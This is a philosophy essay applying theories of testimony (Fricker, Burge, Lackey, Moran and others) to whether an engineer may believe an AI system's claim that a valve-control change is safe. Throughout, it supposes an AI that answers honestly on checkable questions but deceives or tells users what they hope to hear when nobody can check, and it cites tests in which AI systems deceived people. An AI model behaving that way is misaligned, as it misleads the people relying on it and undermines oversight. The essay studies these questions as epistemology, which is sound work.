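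Fricker thinks a hearer gets better evidence from working out why a speaker said something, using what he knows of her beliefs and desires, than from her track record. If a reliable friend reports a flying saucer, her record is a reason to believe her, but the hearer wants to know whether she is joking, has been tricked, or really saw one.

The safety of a valve program is not an everyday matter, so the engineer can't assume that the system is competent. The default in favour of sincerity is also in doubt, because Fricker bases it on a fact about people, that nearly all their utterances that seem sincere are sincere. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, applies Fricker's test to chatbots and concludes that even if they are sincere, a hearer cannot judge that they are, because they have no face to watch and it is hard to say what reasons they might have to lie. DuVall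 adds that a person who sometimes declines to answer is more believable when she does answer, whereas a chatbot always replies. This last point is weaker now that many systems sometimes say they don't know, but the engineer would still need to know what makes this system admit ignorance.

DuVall also finds that a language model can meet eight of eleven criteria for a credible expert, including consistency and a good track record. But most of the eight concern competence, and a competent system may still aim at something other than a correct answer.

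### Children and strangers

A three-year-old seems justified in believing her parents, though she is too young to have checked whether they are reliable. This is a problem for both kinds of reductionism. Fricker later answered that adults need positive reasons but young children are exempt, because they cannot yet conceive that a speaker might be untrustworthy. The exemption looks ad hoc, because it gives children a right to believe without reasons and then withdraws it as they grow up. Experiments by the psychologist Paul Harris and others give it some support, though, by suggesting that children start to discriminate between speakers early. By about the age of four, they prefer to learn new words from someone who has named familiar objects correctly. The engineer may have as little experience of AI systems as a child has of people, but she can't claim the exemption, because she knows the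 system might be wrong.

Directions from a stranger are a harder case. A traveller in a new country asks a passer-by where her hotel is, and he tells her it is three blocks down the road. She seems justified in believing him, although she knows nothing about him and little about how people there answer such questions. Tim Kenyon replies that a hearer who knows almost nothing about the speaker can still draw on the context. In this case, the question is easy for anyone who lives nearby, a passer-by has nothing to gain from sending her the wrong way, and she will find out within minutes whether he was right.

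This is a good reply, and it explains why trusting the stranger seems natural. But it works because the context lets us judge the stranger's competence and interests, and the engineer can't judge the system's. Her question is hard, she doesn't know what the system gains by saying "safe", and she will find out whether it was right only by running the program on the plant.

### Whether hearers can spot a lie

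Local reductionism requires hearers to be reasonably good at monitoring speakers. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2009) argues that they are not. The main evidence is a 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, covering 206 documents and 24,483 judges. In the experiments, people tried to tell lies from truths as they heard or watched them, without training or special equipment. On average they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies.

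Such monitoring achieves little. Suppose a hearer receives 1,000 statements, of which 100 are lies. If she accepts them all, 90 per cent of the statements she accepts are honest. If she monitors as well as the average judge, she accepts 549 of the honest statements and 53 of the lies, which raises the honest share to about 91 per cent but means rejecting 351 honest statements.

Michaelian uses a slightly higher accuracy figure, 57 per cent, from an earlier review and still concludes that monitoring is about as reliable as blind trust. Monitoring works only if most lies come with real signs of lying and hearers watch for those signs rather than the ones in folklore. Michaelian accepts Fricker's claim that hearers need reasons but denies that watching the speaker usually provides them. Joseph Shieber has drawn a similarly pessimistic conclusion from the psychological evidence.

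Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony*, replies to Shieber that a laboratory result does not show how well people detect lies in everyday life. Researchers who led people through a building full of holograms and trick mirrors would find that eyesight was unreliable, but only in that building. Fricker also describes Ella, a teenager who can tell when her friends are lying, which they do rarely and badly. When her family moves to a city where her new classmates lie often and well, the same skill is no longer enough. A hearer's filter is effective if it would stop every false statement she might easily meet, so its effectiveness depends on where she is.

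Dan Sperber argues in a 2013 reply to Michaelian that speakers are honest largely because hearers are vigilant. Hearers compare what they are told with what they already know, and they remember who has misled them. Even if a liar's face shows no sign of the lie, hearers may discover it later and stop trusting the liar. An experiment with strangers on video removes most of the information that this vigilance uses. Research outside the laboratory supports Sperber. When Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students in 2002 how they had discovered a lie, most had relied on other people, physical evidence or a confession, and very few on the liar's manner alone. Michaelian thinks such research justifies a more moderate pessimism.

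Fricker and Sperber give a fair defence of ordinary trust. But Fricker's reply protects people in honest surroundings, and the engineer is more like Ella on her first day at the new school, except that the engineer doesn't know whether her surroundings are honest. Sperber's defence requires that lies be discovered and that the liar suffer for them. If the system's answer about the valves is false, the engineer may discover this only when a valve jams, and losing her trust may not matter to the system.

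If a speaker might easily have lied, the effective filter standard implies that a hearer can gain knowledge from a true statement only if she would have detected the lie. Fricker then questions whether knowledge always requires this much. If it does, the engineer does not know that the change is safe, even if the system is telling the truth, unless false answers of this kind are so rare that she could not easily have received one. She would need evidence about the system to tell whether they are that rare.

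### The developer's word

The engineer could ask where each of her reasons for believing the system came from. The tests she ran herself don't depend on anyone's word. Neither does her record of answers that turned out to be right, although it is weak evidence about answers she could never check. If she asks the system why the change is safe, its explanation is more testimony from the same source, except for any steps she can verify. Her colleagues' good opinion of the system is also testimony. She has worked with them for years and has her own grounds for trusting them, but they could check no more than she could.

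Most of what she knows about the system's training and its performance on published tests comes from the company that built it. On the strict condition, she can't use this information until she has grounds other than testimony for trusting the company. On Fricker's looser reading she may use it, because the company and the system are different speakers. But she must then ask whether the company is sincere and competent, and it is an interested source, since it earns money if she believes that its product is honest.

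Coady's circle can easily reappear here. The engineer trusts the system because the developer reports that it passed tests for honesty. She trusts the report because an industry reviewer repeats it, but the reviewer got the results from the developer. Using another AI system to check the first may only add another source to the circle. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, suggest that when two AI agents disagree, a third "verifier" agent could examine their records and decide between them. The verifier might be useful, but someone would have to establish that it was reliable without taking its word for it.

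She can break the circle in places by repeating a published test herself or reading what outside assessors of AI companies have found. She can also give more weight to the failures a developer admits than to the successes it advertises, as the car buyer does when the salesman admits that the clutch is worn. Fricker's advice to explain why a speaker said something is also easier to follow with the developer than with the system, because the motives of a company with a product to sell are familiar. But even an honest developer may only be able to guess what the system aims at, so it is not yet a competent witness on that question.

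### Why the usual checks work badly

People often judge unfamiliar sources without investigating who wrote them. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) describes five ways of doing this and argues that chatbots undermine each one. A reader can ask whether the source is an authority, whether it reads as though its writer knows the subject, and whether the claim is plausible. She can also check whether the source is right about things she already knows, which Magnus calls calibration, or compare several sources, which he calls sampling.

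Magnus's argument about authority has aged worst. He claims that a chatbot models only how people talk, not the world, so it cannot care whether what it says is true. One of his examples is a pair of lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The chatbot had told one of them that the cases were in legal databases, which it could not consult. Current systems can search for sources and link to them, and Marchal and colleagues describe research agents that compare findings across several sources and review their own reasoning. The lawyers' mistake is still instructive because they relied on ChatGPT to verify its own claims.

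The point about style has held up better. People usually pick up an expert's way of talking while learning the subject, so their fluency is some evidence of knowledge. A language model can learn the style separately, so its fluency isn't evidence of knowledge in the same way. Plausibility is useful mainly for rejecting absurd answers. Neither "safe" nor "unsafe" is absurd, so plausibility doesn't help the engineer.

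Calibration matters most to her, because her tests of the system on old changes are a form of calibration. Magnus explains that calibration works with ordinary sources because it would be a coincidence if a source stopped being reliable just where the hearer's own knowledge ran out. His example of how it can fail is the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science. The version of ChatGPT he used through 2023 could give a good account of the well-known argument behind the thesis and then get the thesis itself quite wrong.

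That example shows a gap in knowledge, which newer systems may have filled. But training can also produce the coincidence that Magnus describes. Raters can mark down only the errors they notice, so training may do little to reduce errors they can't check. If the raters knew about as much as the engineer does, the system could become unreliable near the point where her own knowledge ends. Her tests would then be least informative about the questions she needs the system to answer.

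Calibration also assumes that the source stays the same. Magnus points out that developers keep altering their systems, sometimes to remove one embarrassing answer, so a system's past record may not apply to its current version. Sampling is less useful if different systems give similar answers, and Marchal and colleagues warn that systems trained on overlapping data for similar objectives may converge. Magnus concludes that anyone who relies on a chatbot should be able to explain clearly why, which is close to what reductionists ask of hearers in general. He does not claim to have proved that nobody can trust a chatbot, since there may be other methods and people can combine these five.

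### What would count as a good reason

Marchal and colleagues try to specify when trust in an AI system is well placed. Before people rely on the system, it should demonstrate its competence in the relevant field by meeting agreed thresholds in tests run by experts. Its claims should be falsifiable, meaning that it gives its evidence, its reasoning and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. It should also behave as an honest and intellectually humble person would, whatever is going on inside it. They add that human experts owe much of their credibility to institutions such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty, and that AI systems need something similar, including secure records of which system produced a claim and from what sources.

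The paper comes from an interested source, since its authors work at Google, which sells AI systems. That matters less than it would for a test result, because readers can judge the argument for themselves. The paper also acknowledges how far current systems fall short. Detecting strategic deceit remains an open problem, and the reasoning a system displays may be a plausible story about an answer it reached in some other way.

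Falsifiability would help the engineer most. Suppose the system answered that the change is safe as long as two particular valves never open together, and pointed to the lines of the program that prevent this. She could read those lines instead of trusting the system on that point, but she would still have to trust it that nothing else could go wrong. She would also have to be careful, since Marchal and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on a system simply because it offered an explanation.

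The requirement of honest behaviour is harder to use. Marchal and colleagues say that a system's inner states don't matter if it reliably behaves honestly, and the engineer could agree. But "reliably" has to include the occasions when nobody can check. The requirement correctly describes a system that deserves trust, but a system could meet it without giving her any way to tell, and reductionists hold that the hearer must herself have the reason to believe what she is told.

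She might object that this standard would stop her from doing her job. She has never tested the steel in the valves, and relies on a data sheet from a manufacturer that wanted to sell them. A reductionist can answer that she has better grounds for trusting the data sheet than the AI system's answer. Engineers have learned from valve failures for generations, other firms can cut a valve open and test the steel, and a manufacturer has little reason to expect a false figure to stay hidden. She knows about these checks partly through testimony, so she may still not meet the strict condition, but Fricker's local version allows her to rely on that testimony. For the AI system's answer, she has only her own tests, which may not cover this case, and the word of a developer that may not know. By the reductionist's standard, this makes the answer worth investigating but does not justify believing that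 the change is safe.

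## Anti-reductionism and the default right to believe

Under the reductionist's standard, the engineer should not yet believe that her change is safe. Thomas Reid rejected any such standard in 1764, writing that if people accepted only what they had tested, most could not find reasons to believe even a thousandth of what they are told, and children could learn nothing from anyone. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) quotes this passage as an early defence of the default right to believe.

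Reid explained trust by two natural dispositions. The principle of veracity is a speaker's tendency to tell the truth and to use words to express what he really thinks. The principle of credulity is a hearer's tendency to believe what others tell her. Reid argued that nobody has to learn credulity, because small children are the most trusting people and experience makes them more careful. If trust came from reasoning and experience, it would grow as they do, and adults would be the most trusting.

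Reid also compared testimony with perception. Someone who presses her hand on a table has a certain feeling and immediately believes that something hard is there. The feeling is a sign, and human nature leads her from it to the belief without any reasoning. Words are signs too, and Reid thought that we move from a speaker's words to belief in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that whatever reason we have for treating perception as a basic source of justification, we have a similar reason for treating testimony as one. It also says that people have a third disposition, a sense of when not to trust a speaker.

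Reid's two principles depend on each other. Credulity serves a hearer well only when speakers tend to tell the truth. Reid could assume that nature or God had given people both credulity and veracity. The engineer brings credulity to the AI system, but any veracity the system has must come from its training, and she doesn't know what that training rewarded.

### Could most reports be false?

Reid's account seems to allow that speakers might have been made with no tendency to tell the truth. C. A. J. Coady argued in his 1992 book that a whole community of such speakers is impossible. If Hume was right that we learn only from experience that reports match facts, visitors to Mars might discover that Martian reports don't match the facts at all. But the visitors would first have to learn what Martian sentences mean, which they can do only by noticing when Martians use them. If Martians utter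 a certain word as readily in front of a rock or in an empty field as in front of a tree, nothing makes it their word for a tree. Martian children would have the same difficulty. Coady concludes that if most reports in a language were false, nobody could understand it, and so its speakers would not be making reports at all.

This is a strong argument against the idea that testimony in general might be worthless, but it helps much less with a particular source. The engineer can understand the system's English because millions of people have used English to say true things, and a liar can use the same language to deceive. The argument also concerns the overall share of true reports. Suppose a system correctly answers a thousand ordinary questions for every question that nobody can check. It could get all the uncheckable ones wrong and still be right 99.9 per cent of the time, which is more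 than enough for anyone to learn what its words mean.

Coady's argument is close to W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which says that an interpreter must assume the people she interprets are right about most things. Begby's *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of Tyler Burge's book of the same name, retells Burge's story of asking Quine whether this principle was empirically grounded. Quine was silent for a full minute, then answered, "Perhaps it's not." Burge went on to look for a basis other than experience for the right to believe what people say.

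### Burge's argument from reason

Burge's (1993) Acceptance Principle gives a person the right to accept anything that she understands and that someone presents to her as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. She needn't know the principle to have this right. Burge means the principle as the starting point for reasoning about a speaker. He concedes, with some exaggeration, that it may never settle whether someone over eleven should believe a speaker, since older people usually know other things that bear on the question.

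The argument for the principle has two main steps. The first is that an intelligible statement is a sign that a rational being produced it. To state that the train leaves at nine, a source must have beliefs and intentions. It can have these only if it handles reasons more or less properly, by drawing conclusions from evidence and acting on what it believes.

The second step goes from a rational source to truth. A rational being has capacities, such as memory and reasoning, that normally give it true beliefs, and it corrects its mistakes. Insofar as it is rational, it also won't make statements about matters it isn't competent to judge. So a rational source is a sign of truth, and since an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, it is a sign of truth too.

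Both signs can mislead, so the right to believe lapses when there are stronger reasons against believing. Neither step depends on how often people have told the truth in the past, which is why Burge calls the argument a priori, meaning that its force doesn't come from experience. The steps also don't depend on the source being human, and Graham points out that it could equally be a Martian or an intelligent blob. If the argument works, the engineer could have a right to believe an AI system without knowing anything about how it was trained.

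Graham admits that for a long time he "just didn't get" why a speaker's rationality should be a sign that the speaker is telling the truth. A rational being may have many true beliefs and still say something else when that suits it. A car salesman who lies about the brakes is reasoning well about how to sell a car. Burge himself had raised the problem that lying can be rational.

He answers that reason has more than one function. It serves to help a person get what she wants, but also to present truth regardless of anyone's interests. A liar may be doing what is best for himself, all things considered, but he sets the first function against the second, and to that extent he is not fully rational. A hearer with no special reason to suspect this conflict may presume that there is none, just as she may presume that a generally rational person isn't being irrational now.

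Burge supports the second function by pointing out that a person's interests don't change what the evidence supports. Graham illustrates this with two scientists competing for a prize. One wins if an experiment gives a positive result, and the other wins if the result is negative. If it is negative, both have the same reason to believe that it is. A wife who convinces herself that her husband is faithful, despite strong evidence that he isn't, may be happier, but she is irrational in an important way. Burge thinks lying to others involves a similar failure of rationality.

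A bolder answer is that lying is never rational, so the problem doesn't arise. Batoon defends this answer in *Unified Agency, Rational Lies, and the Murderers at the Door* and traces it to Kant's prohibition of lying. Burge's own position is easier to accept, because he can admit that lying serves the salesman's interests and is, in that sense, rational.

### Graham's three doubts

Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that Burge has shown that it follows from the nature of reason. The first doubt concerns Burge's apparent assumption that anything with a function reliably fulfils it when working normally in normal conditions. A heart does, but a rabbit's danger detector may raise more false alarms than true ones. Detecting danger is still its function, because even occasional detection keeps rabbits alive. So even if reason has the function of presenting truth to others, it might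 do so only often enough to be useful.

The second doubt is about where a speaker's beliefs come from. Graham compares testimony to memory, which gives you true beliefs now only if the beliefs you stored were true. People learn much of what they tell us by looking and listening. Burge once thought perception must, by its nature, be reliable in normal conditions, but he had given up this view by 2003. Without that view, he can't show by reasoning alone that what sincere speakers pass on will mostly be true.

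The third doubt is about the function of presenting truth. Graham distinguishes an impersonal function, giving a thinker true beliefs whatever she would like to believe, from a transpersonal one, giving true beliefs to other people. The scientists and the wife are evidence only for the impersonal function. We can't believe things at will, but asserting is an action, and people choose their actions by weighing what they want. In a comparison Graham borrows from David Owens, someone who believes against the evidence because it pays to do so has failed as a thinker, while someone who takes a nap because she wants rest more than fresh air hasn't failed at anything. A person who lies after weighing the reasons for and against seems more like the napper.

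The second doubt seems to concern only competence. Graham says that it and the first doubt concern both sincerity and competence, and that the third concerns sincerity. But a speaker who misperceives something can still be sincere, and Graham allows that sincerity might follow from the nature of reason even if the reliability of perception doesn't.

The first doubt does bear on sincerity, and it applies well to a trained system. Developers may give a system the function of answering truthfully, and it may answer enough questions truthfully to satisfy them without doing so on most of the questions that nobody can check. But the third doubt is the most serious for the engineer. Even if she supposes that the system reasons superbly about control programs and that its beliefs about them, if it has any, are nearly all true, she still needs to know why it would pass those beliefs on to her. Burge's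 answer depends on a function of reason that he has not shown to exist.

If the default right doesn't come from reason itself, it may come from facts about human social life. Herbert (2025) argues in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge* that social norms put pressure on speakers and make true statements far more common than false ones. That would explain why you may believe a stranger who tells you the time. But a right that rests on how human societies treat liars doesn't obviously extend to an AI, which has never lived in a human society.

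### The notebook the aliens dropped

Jennifer Lackey invented a case to show that having no reason for doubt is not enough to justify believing testimony. Sam is walking in a forest when he sees an alien drop a book. He has never encountered its kind and knows nothing about its planet. The book seems to be a diary in English, and after reading the first page, Sam believes that some of the aliens were eaten by tigers while exploring Earth. The diary is in fact in English, and its author is reliable. Lackey thinks it is still plainly irrational for Sam to believe it. For all Sam knows, these aliens regard deception as normal, their diaries are what we would call science fiction, or the language is "Twenglish", which looks exactly like English but uses the word "not" to affirm things.

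In Lackey's example, Sam believes what he reads in an alien's diary without knowing the alien's motives. According to Lackey, he has no defeater, because he has no more reason to think the diary unreliable than to think it reliable. If she is right, anti-reductionists must say that his belief is justified, and their view permits gullibility.

Malagutti (2023), in *An a priori Shift in Non-Reductionist Accounts of Testimony*, sets out the two ways anti-reductionists can answer her: they can say that Sam is justified after all, or they can argue that he has a defeater. Perrine, in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*, argues that he has a defeater. Sam is an adult who knows many ways in which testimony can go wrong. With human speakers, he also knows from experience that the stranger possibilities hardly ever occur, so he can dismiss them. He knows that he has no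 such experience of aliens. He therefore ought to doubt the diary, whether or not he does, and this gives him a normative defeater.

Lackey could object that this concedes reductionism, since Sam's problem is that he lacks evidence that aliens are reliable. Perrine replies that lacking such evidence is not enough to create the defeater, and varies the case to show this. If Sam finds the diary without seeing who dropped it, and its contents don't reveal that the author is an alien, he will reasonably take the author to be human, and he can learn from it. If Sam is four years old, he can learn from the diary even though he saw the alien, because he doesn't know how testimony can go wrong. Only someone who knows both that the source is new and that testimony can fail has a duty to doubt.

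Malagutti thinks this is unfair to the alien. Everything Sam knows about testimony comes from dealing with people, yet Perrine lets him infer from it that aliens may deceive and not that they seldom do. Malagutti thinks Sam should be able to draw both inferences or neither. But there is a good reason to treat them differently. One case is enough to show that something can happen, whereas knowing how often it happens requires a representative sample. A driver who has only driven on tarmac knows that cars can skid, but she would be foolish to conclude that they skid as rarely on a frozen lake.

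Malagutti concludes that only an account like Burge's can answer Lackey, because it doesn't base the default right on what hearers have learned about people. That answer depends on the argument from reason, and so on the function that Graham doubts. Perrine's answer doesn't depend on that argument, and he thinks Burge could accept his answer, since the Acceptance Principle allows for stronger reasons without specifying what they are.

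The engineer is better placed than Sam in some ways. She does not need to worry about Twenglish, and the source is no longer new to her, because she has already checked many of the system's answers. But Perrine's defeater still seems to apply, because she has learned little from those checks about what the system does when nobody can catch it. On that point she is in much the same position as Sam, and like him, she knows enough about testimony to see that this matters.

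Adults don't in practice believe anything on a speaker's word alone. Smith, in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, argues that people can't help combining what they hear with their memories, beliefs and experience, and treats this as a reason to change anti-reductionism or give it up. Anti-reductionists can reply, with Burge, that a belief can have extra support without needing it. But once the engineer has grounds for doubt, ignoring them doesn't restore the default right to believe that the four-year-old has.

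### Staying alert

Lackey's case concerns what a hearer ought to doubt, but another version of the gullibility objection concerns how she listens. Herbert describes Sanford Goldberg's character Polyanna, who thinks so well of people that it never occurs to her that a speaker might be lying or mistaken. Suppose someone tells her something true, and there happens to be no reason to doubt it. She has no defeater, so on the simplest form of anti-reductionism she is justified in believing it. But she would have believed the speaker just as readily if there had been excellent reasons for doubt. Fricker calls views that allow this "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

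Goldberg and David Henderson respond by adding a requirement to the default right. Besides having no undefeated defeaters, a hearer must be alert enough to notice defeaters if there were any. This excludes Polyanna without requiring anyone to have positive reasons for trust. Similarly, a guard can let people through a gate without evidence of their good character, provided he would stop someone carrying a crowbar.

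This monitoring needn't be deliberate. Herbert reports Goldberg's suggestion that people constantly and unconsciously check whether what they hear fits what they already believe. When it doesn't, they stop to think, and may then reject the statement or change their beliefs. Other writers include sensitivity to the speaker's manner and track record in this monitoring.

Herbert argues that if reliability is what matters, monitoring speakers is redundant. If most speakers are honest, hearers who accept everything will mostly form true beliefs, so their trust is already reliable. If most speakers are dishonest, experiments on lie detection suggest that monitoring won't protect hearers from false beliefs. Defenders of the monitoring requirement must therefore appeal to something other than reliability. They might say that Polyanna is irrational even if she never comes to harm, just as someone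 who never looks before crossing a road is careless even if no car ever comes.

The engineer would stop believing the system if it contradicted itself or called a change safe that she knew to be faulty, so she seems to meet Goldberg and Henderson's requirement. But she meets it however dishonest the system is, as long as its dishonest answers look like its honest ones. She wrote the change hoping that it would be safe, so the answer "safe" fits everything she believes about the program, and she could be alert and still accept it when it is false.

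A stricter requirement is that the engineer would notice if the answer were false. She fails it because she can't check the answer. But few hearers could meet it when they ask a stranger for directions, so an anti-reductionist who adopted it would give up most of the default right. The milder requirement is a reasonable test of whether a hearer is careless, and the engineer can pass it without learning anything about the system's aims.

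### Normal conditions

Burge thinks a person can have a right to believe a source even when the source is bad. This follows from his account of entitlement, which starts from how we assess anything that has a function. A healthy tick may search for blood as well as a tick can and find no animal. It hasn't fulfilled its function, but nothing was wrong with how it searched. Similarly, a belief can be false even though nothing was wrong with how it was formed. A person is entitled to a belief if the capacity that produced it is working normally on this occasion and reliably produces true beliefs in normal conditions.

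Graham explains that normal conditions are those that account for how a capacity came to be what it is, whether or not they are usual. We judge a heart by how it works in a body, even in a laboratory where most hearts are on a shelf. For understanding speech, normal conditions are those in which the human capacity for language evolved and those in which each of us learned to talk. Burge's framework implies that if speakers weren't reliably sincere and competent in those conditions, we wouldn't have the right to believe them at all.

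A hearer keeps her entitlement when she leaves these conditions without knowing it. A traveller who arrives in a town where everyone lies to visitors is as entitled to believe the townspeople as she was to believe her neighbours at home, until she has some reason to suspect that they lie. Burge's principle applies even to a brain in a vat that only seems to hear people talking. Malmgren (2013), in *A Priori Testimony Revisited*, confirms that on Burge's account a vivid hallucination of someone saying something can give a person a warrant to believe it. She can't gain knowledge this way, though, because that requires a real source that knows.

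This affects the dispute over whether AI output is testimony. Even if the system asserts nothing, the engineer could still have Burge's entitlement if it seems to her that someone has told her the change is safe. Whether the output is testimony would matter to whether she can know that the change is safe, since knowledge needs a source that knows, but not to whether she has a right to believe it.

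Conversations with AI systems probably fall outside normal conditions, because the engineer, like everyone before her, learned to talk from people. (A child who grows up asking a chatbot questions may be a different case, and it isn't clear what Burge should say about her.) If these conversations do fall outside normal conditions, the hearer keeps the right to believe only while she has no reason to think that conditions are abnormal. Suppose a colleague reads "the change is safe" in an email and naturally assumes that another engineer wrote it. He is entitled to believe it. The engineer may not be, even though she is better informed, because her knowledge that the words came from an AI can be a defeater that he lacks.

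The colleague's position also shows that the entitlement is of little use to someone deciding whether to run the program. He is entitled to believe the system because his capacity for understanding speech works properly and was formed among honest people. He would be just as entitled if the system called every change safe. The entitlement means he can't be faulted for his belief, but it doesn't indicate how likely the valves are to jam.

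### Is fluent text still a sign of reason?

Burge first took intelligible speech as a sign of a rational source. When he published his argument, almost nothing except a person could produce pages of sensible statements on any subject. A language model can, so the engineer has to ask whether its fluency still indicates a rational source and, if so, which one.

Burge's 1998 paper "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" extended his account of testimony to mathematical proofs that rely on computers and to the problem of how we know that other minds exist, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*. The best-known computer proof dates from 1976, when mathematicians showed that four colours are enough for any map, using a program to check far more cases than they could have checked by hand. Some philosophers concluded that anyone who relied on the program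 was relying on an experiment. Burge held that a mathematician can accept a computer's result much as she accepts a colleague's, and that her right to do so needn't come from evidence about the machine. The computer doesn't need a mind of its own, because an intelligible message is a sign of a mind somewhere behind it.

Burge later withdrew part of this. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, reports that by 2011 Burge had accepted that beliefs based on testimony always depend partly on experience, since a hearer has to perceive the words. But Burge did not withdraw the claim the engineer would need, that understanding and reason are what make testimony reliable in normal conditions.

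The computer-proof argument suits a program whose designers specified what it should check and what its output should mean. If the program prints that every case has passed, the designers' reasoning connects those words with the cases. The AI system's answer also has minds behind it, including the system's developers and the millions of people who wrote the text it learned from, but none of them reasoned about this valve program. Burge's second step infers the truth of a statement from the rationality of its source. That inference requires the statement to rest on the source's own grasp of the matter, so people who had no view about the valves can't be the source it needs.

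The other candidate for the rational source is the system itself. If it can find faults in long programs, explain them and revise its conclusions when someone shows it a mistake, it does much of what Burge expects of a rational source. Whether this amounts to having beliefs and intentions is disputed, but suppose that it does. Then the first step of the argument holds, and the second gives the engineer some reason to think the system competent. To think it sincere, she must rely on the claim that reason has the function of presenting truth to others, whatever the speaker's interests. But a system that reasons well will also be good at achieving whatever its training has led it to aim at, and if that is her approval, its reasoning may lead it to the answer she hopes for.

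The argument therefore doesn't give her what she needs, whether or not the system is rational. If it isn't, the only rational sources are people who knew nothing about her program. If it is, its fluency is evidence of ability, which wasn't her main doubt.

### Does public evidence of deception take the right away?

Suppose, however, that Burge is right and the engineer begins with a default right to believe the system. Researchers have published cases in which AI systems deceived people in tests. If she has read about these cases, she must deal with the doubt they raise. If she hasn't, they may still count against her belief as normative defeaters.

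Anti-reductionists disagree about whether a report the hearer hasn't read can defeat her entitlement to believe. Burge says that defeaters must be available to the hearer, but "available" could include a report she could find in a minute. Herbert takes him to mean reasons that she has and can call to mind, in which case an unread report doesn't threaten her entitlement. Lackey's definition of a normative defeater, which Perrine quotes, includes doubts that the available evidence ought to raise, so on that view it matters whether the engineer should have looked. Someone who uses a chatbot to settle a bet about capital cities has no duty to look for such a report, but an engineer responsible for pressure valves surely does, just as she should know about a recall of the valves.

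Even evidence that a hearer ought to have may not be enough to defeat her default right to believe. Everybody knows that people lie, and nobody thinks that this alone forbids believing a stranger. Burge allows for occasional lies and requires a special reason to suspect one. Machines are different because of what else the hearer knows. She can often see that a stranger has nothing to gain by misleading her, so she can use what she knows about human lying to judge when to worry and when not to. Evidence that AI systems sometimes deceive gives her a reason to worry but no way to judge when she needn't, unless it also shows in what circumstances they deceive and that hers are not among them.

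The public evidence is therefore a normative defeater for the engineer, provided it concerns systems reasonably like the one she is using. It undercuts the system's answer without suggesting that the change is dangerous, and other evidence could defeat it. In Malagutti's example, you may believe a frequent liar's statement because you learn that he was connected to an extremely reliable polygraph when he made it. The engineer would need comparable evidence for this answer, which a default right to believe can't provide.

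## Accounts that rest on the speaker's responsibility

If a human consultant told the engineer that her change was safe, he would also have given her his word. She could demand an explanation from him if a valve jammed, and she could refer her manager to him if the manager asked why she had run the program. Some philosophers think a hearer's right to believe comes from this relationship, and that both reductionists and anti-reductionists have overlooked it.

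### Telling as giving one's word

On the assurance view, a speaker gives the hearer a reason to believe by taking responsibility for the truth of what is said. Richard Moran defends this view in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) and argues that this reason differs in kind from ordinary evidence. He uses two cases from Grice. In one, someone shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. In the other, someone draws the same scene and shows Mr X the drawing. The photograph would inform Mr X even if he found it by accident, but the drawing informs him only if he sees that the person who drew it intends him to believe what it shows, and takes that intention as a reason to believe it.

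A speaker's intention that we believe something is by itself a weak reason to believe it, since people want us to do many things that we have no reason to do. Moran adds that the speaker takes responsibility for the hearer's coming to believe something true, as Faulkner (2020) explains in *Testimony and Trust*. Defenders of the view conclude that a guarantee is not evidence. A fingerprint shows that someone was in a room even if he left the print by accident, but a guarantee has to be given deliberately.

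Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes telling as an invitation to trust. The speaker intends to give the hearer a right to believe something simply by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. If you tell a man that it is noon and he doesn't treat your words as any reason to think so, he slights you. He doesn't slight you if he saw you bang your watch against a lamp-post, because then he doubts only the watch. A passer-by who overhears you and ignores what you said doesn't slight you either, because you didn't invite him to trust you.

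When you tell someone something, they can ask for your reasons and complain if you have none, so speakers sometimes avoid telling. In Hinchman's example, Stephen thinks that Anna was cruel to her mother, but he knows that saying so would start a row. He muses aloud, as if to himself, that some of Anna's remarks did seem a bit cruel. Anna finds out what he thinks but can't call him to account for it. A speaker can also make a claim, add "don't take my word for it", and name a book where the listener can look it up. Hinchman thinks this speaker has still asserted the claim but has withdrawn the telling.

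Developers' warnings about chatbots have much the same effect. An article in The Conversation quotes OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "may be inaccurate, untruthful, and otherwise misleading at times". The article applies the assurance view and concludes that ChatGPT can't take responsibility for what it says, so people may sometimes rely on it, as they rely on an automatic sprinkler, but shouldn't trust it. Even if a machine could vouch for what it says, OpenAI's warning shows that the company doesn't vouch for ChatGPT's statements.

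### What a guarantee from an unreliable speaker is worth

A consultant who is usually wrong about control programs might sincerely guarantee that the change is safe, and even offer to resign if a valve jams. His guarantee seems worthless as evidence, because it doesn't make the valves any less likely to jam.

On Hinchman's account, trust gives a hearer a right to believe only if the speaker is trustworthy on the subject and there is no evidence to the contrary that the hearer ought to have. He compares this with memory. You can be entitled to believe that you had cereal for breakfast without evidence that your memory is reliable, but it must be reliable. Hinchman thinks his account avoids the faults he finds in both older views. Reductionists make trust reasonable only when the hearer has enough evidence to do without it and can treat the speaker as a "truth-gauge". Anti-reductionists give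 hearers an initial right to believe even an utterly untrustworthy speaker.

But if the speaker has to be reliable anyway, it is unclear what the guarantee adds. Lackey raises this problem with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears without either of you noticing her. Your friend has not assured Evelyn of anything. She knows as much about your friend as you do and is as good at judging what people say, and neither you nor she has any reason for doubt. Her belief that the shop is open seems as well justified as yours.

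A defender of the assurance view could answer that if the shop is shut, you can complain to your friend and Evelyn can't. That difference is real, but it concerns what your friend owes you, not whether the shop is open. Faulkner has a better reply to Lackey, who holds that a hearer's justification depends mainly on whether the speaker's statement is reliable. Faulkner argues that the statement is normally reliable because the speaker has decided to tell the hearer what he knows and has taken responsibility for her believing something true. If so, Evelyn benefits from a guarantee your friend gave you.

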